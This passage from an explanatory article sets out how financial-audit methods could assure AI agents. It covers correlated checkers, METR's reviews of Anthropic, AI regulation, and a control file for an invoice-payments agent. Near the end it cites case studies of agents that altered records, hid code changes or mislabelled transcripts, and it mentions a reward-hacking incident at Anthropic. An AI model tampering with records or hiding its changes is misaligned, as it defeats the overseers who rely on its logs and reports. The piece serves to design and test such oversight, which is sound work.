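They borrow a model from reliability engineering to show why extra checkers of the same type may not help. Let γ be the chance that a shared weakness makes every checker miss a problem, and q the chance that each one misses it for reasons of its own. The chance that k checkers all miss it is:

γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

If all the checkers miss the same 2% of bad invoices (γ) and each independently misses 3% of the rest (q), one checker misses about 4.9% of bad invoices, three miss about 2.0%, and a hundred would still miss 2%. Adding a checker with a different weakness could lower that figure, although Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that even unrelated reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases.

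They also calculated that an ordinary internal audit, made up of the company's own audit team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions, including that 90% of the second agent's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the first. It illustrates how badly such an audit could go, but is not a measurement of real audits.

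METR's October review would not score well on evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and no longer had a veto over METR's risk analysis. Outside scrutiny had already proved useful, since while assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across the transcripts that led it to its fourth hacking incident.

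The company can still withhold evidence from readers. In the November assessment, METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Investors can rely on a financial audit without seeing the auditor's working papers, because they know which standards the auditor had to follow and the PCAOB inspects the audit firms. Readers of an AI evaluation have no comparable standard or inspector.

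### What the laws ask for

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, explicitly allows statistical safeguards. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The provider must therefore set its tolerance before it measures its failure rate, which COSO's guidance doesn't require. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects. A system can meet the consistency requirement for accuracy by maintaining its accuracy level, even if it doesn't give the same answer every time, so the Act is more permissive than Europe's draft rule for medicines factories.

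These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander, writing in October 2026, refer to the Act "as amended". Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the payments agent would probably fall outside both articles.

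The EU's AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. These began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. For the most powerful models, the code gives training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation, and it calls for mitigations that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. But it also lists misalignment with human intent as a source of risk that developers should consider. The code thus treats a trained refusal as a safeguard and a model's general disposition as something to assess, which is close to the distinction that the audit definitions support.

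California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must describe how they assess their mitigations and use outside evaluators, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require an independent audit, so, as with a SOC 2 report, much depends on what the developer chose to promise.

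The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, comes closest to the structure of a financial audit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors who oversee the rest. Alignment is therefore something the controls monitor, rather than a control itself. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

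The signatories have since agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

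The companies have not set a date for finishing the audits, and no audit criteria appear to be public as of early December. Under the current deadlines, a company could hire an auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. The AICPA doesn't let an accountant give an opinion without suitable criteria, which must be objective and measurable. If each company writes its own standards, a clean result could mean as little as a SOC 2 report on a vague promise.

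The auditors will have some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which later signed the accord. But METR was assessing risk, while an accord auditor is supposed to assess whether controls work. METR's own review of Anthropic shows that the risk can be low even when the evidence for the controls is poor.

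### A control file for the payments agent

The company can write down what it relies on the agent to do, and the evidence for that reliance, in about a page, without waiting for the accord's auditors. The file below assumes the company faces 400 requests a year to pay unapproved payees and 100 false invoices from approved suppliers, averaging $8,000 each, and will accept losses of $80,000 a year.

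| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Objective** | Reasonable assurance that the company does not pay approved suppliers for work they never did |
| **Owner** | Head of accounts payable, who can switch the agent off |
| **Design** | The agent compares each invoice with the order, the delivery record and the supplier's past bills, and refers doubtful ones to a person |
| **Tolerance** | The agent may pay no more than 10% of false invoices: $80,000 ÷ (100 × $8,000) |
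| **Planted tests** | 61 disguised invoices of each of three kinds: invented work, inflated quantities and repeat billing. The agent passes if it pays no more than two of any kind. Skilled testers then make 20 attempts, learning from each refusal, and report their success rate separately |
| **Live sampling** | Each month, staff check 50 paid invoices against evidence from outside the accounts system before reading the agent's reasons. They favour new suppliers and bills just under the payment limit |
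| **Change triggers** | A new model version, instruction or tool; a new kind of fraud; an unexplained shift in the refusal rate. The agent releases nothing until it has passed the planted tests again |
| **Compensating gate** | Software outside the model pays only accounts on the approved list. It sends to a person any payment above $50,000, or any that would take a supplier past $100,000 in a month. The agent can't edit the list, the limits or the log |
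| **Not relied on** | The vendor's general claims about the model's alignment |

An agent that fails on 10% of one kind of invoice would have less than a 5% chance of passing that part of the test. The company needs an agent with a failure rate well below the tolerance, because one that fails on 3% of each kind has only about a 38% chance of passing all three parts, while one that fails on 1% has a 93% chance.

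The company should also test for misconduct by the agent itself. Researchers published a set of case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog so that others can measure this kind of failure. The studies describe agents that altered records, hid changes to code or mislabelled transcripts. A tester could give the payments agent a chance to hide an inconvenient delivery record and see whether it does. The result would be a reason to check that the locked log and the gate work, but it wouldn't count towards the agent's tolerance, because the company relies on those two controls to prevent such tampering.

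With the gate in place, and assuming clean results from the live sampling and a retest after each change, an accountant engaged to report on this control could conclude that it was suitably designed, and operated effectively during the year, to give reasonable assurance that the agent paid no more than 10% of the specified kinds of false invoice. The accountant would also state the confidence level and report the skilled testers' results.

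The remaining exposure is small enough for that conclusion to be useful. The gate stops the 400 requests to unapproved payees, so the company can apply its whole loss allowance to the 100 false invoices. A dishonest supplier could take at most $1.2 million a year through payments the agent can make on its own authority. These losses would pass the $5 million materiality threshold only if at least five suppliers billed the maximum every month without anyone noticing. Control over larger payments depends on the people who review them, so the company would have to test those reviewers as well.

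Without the gate, the same $80,000 has to cover all 500 bad requests. The tolerable failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the number of clean tests needed to support it at 95% confidence rises from 29 to 149. A good agent might still pass, but one that failed 2% of the time would make about ten bad payments a year, and any of them could be for $10 million. The accountant could sign a statement of how many planted invoices the agent had paid, but not a conclusion that the company's payments were under effective control, unless some other control reliably caught large errors in time. Without such a control, the auditor of a listed company would probably have to report a material weakness.
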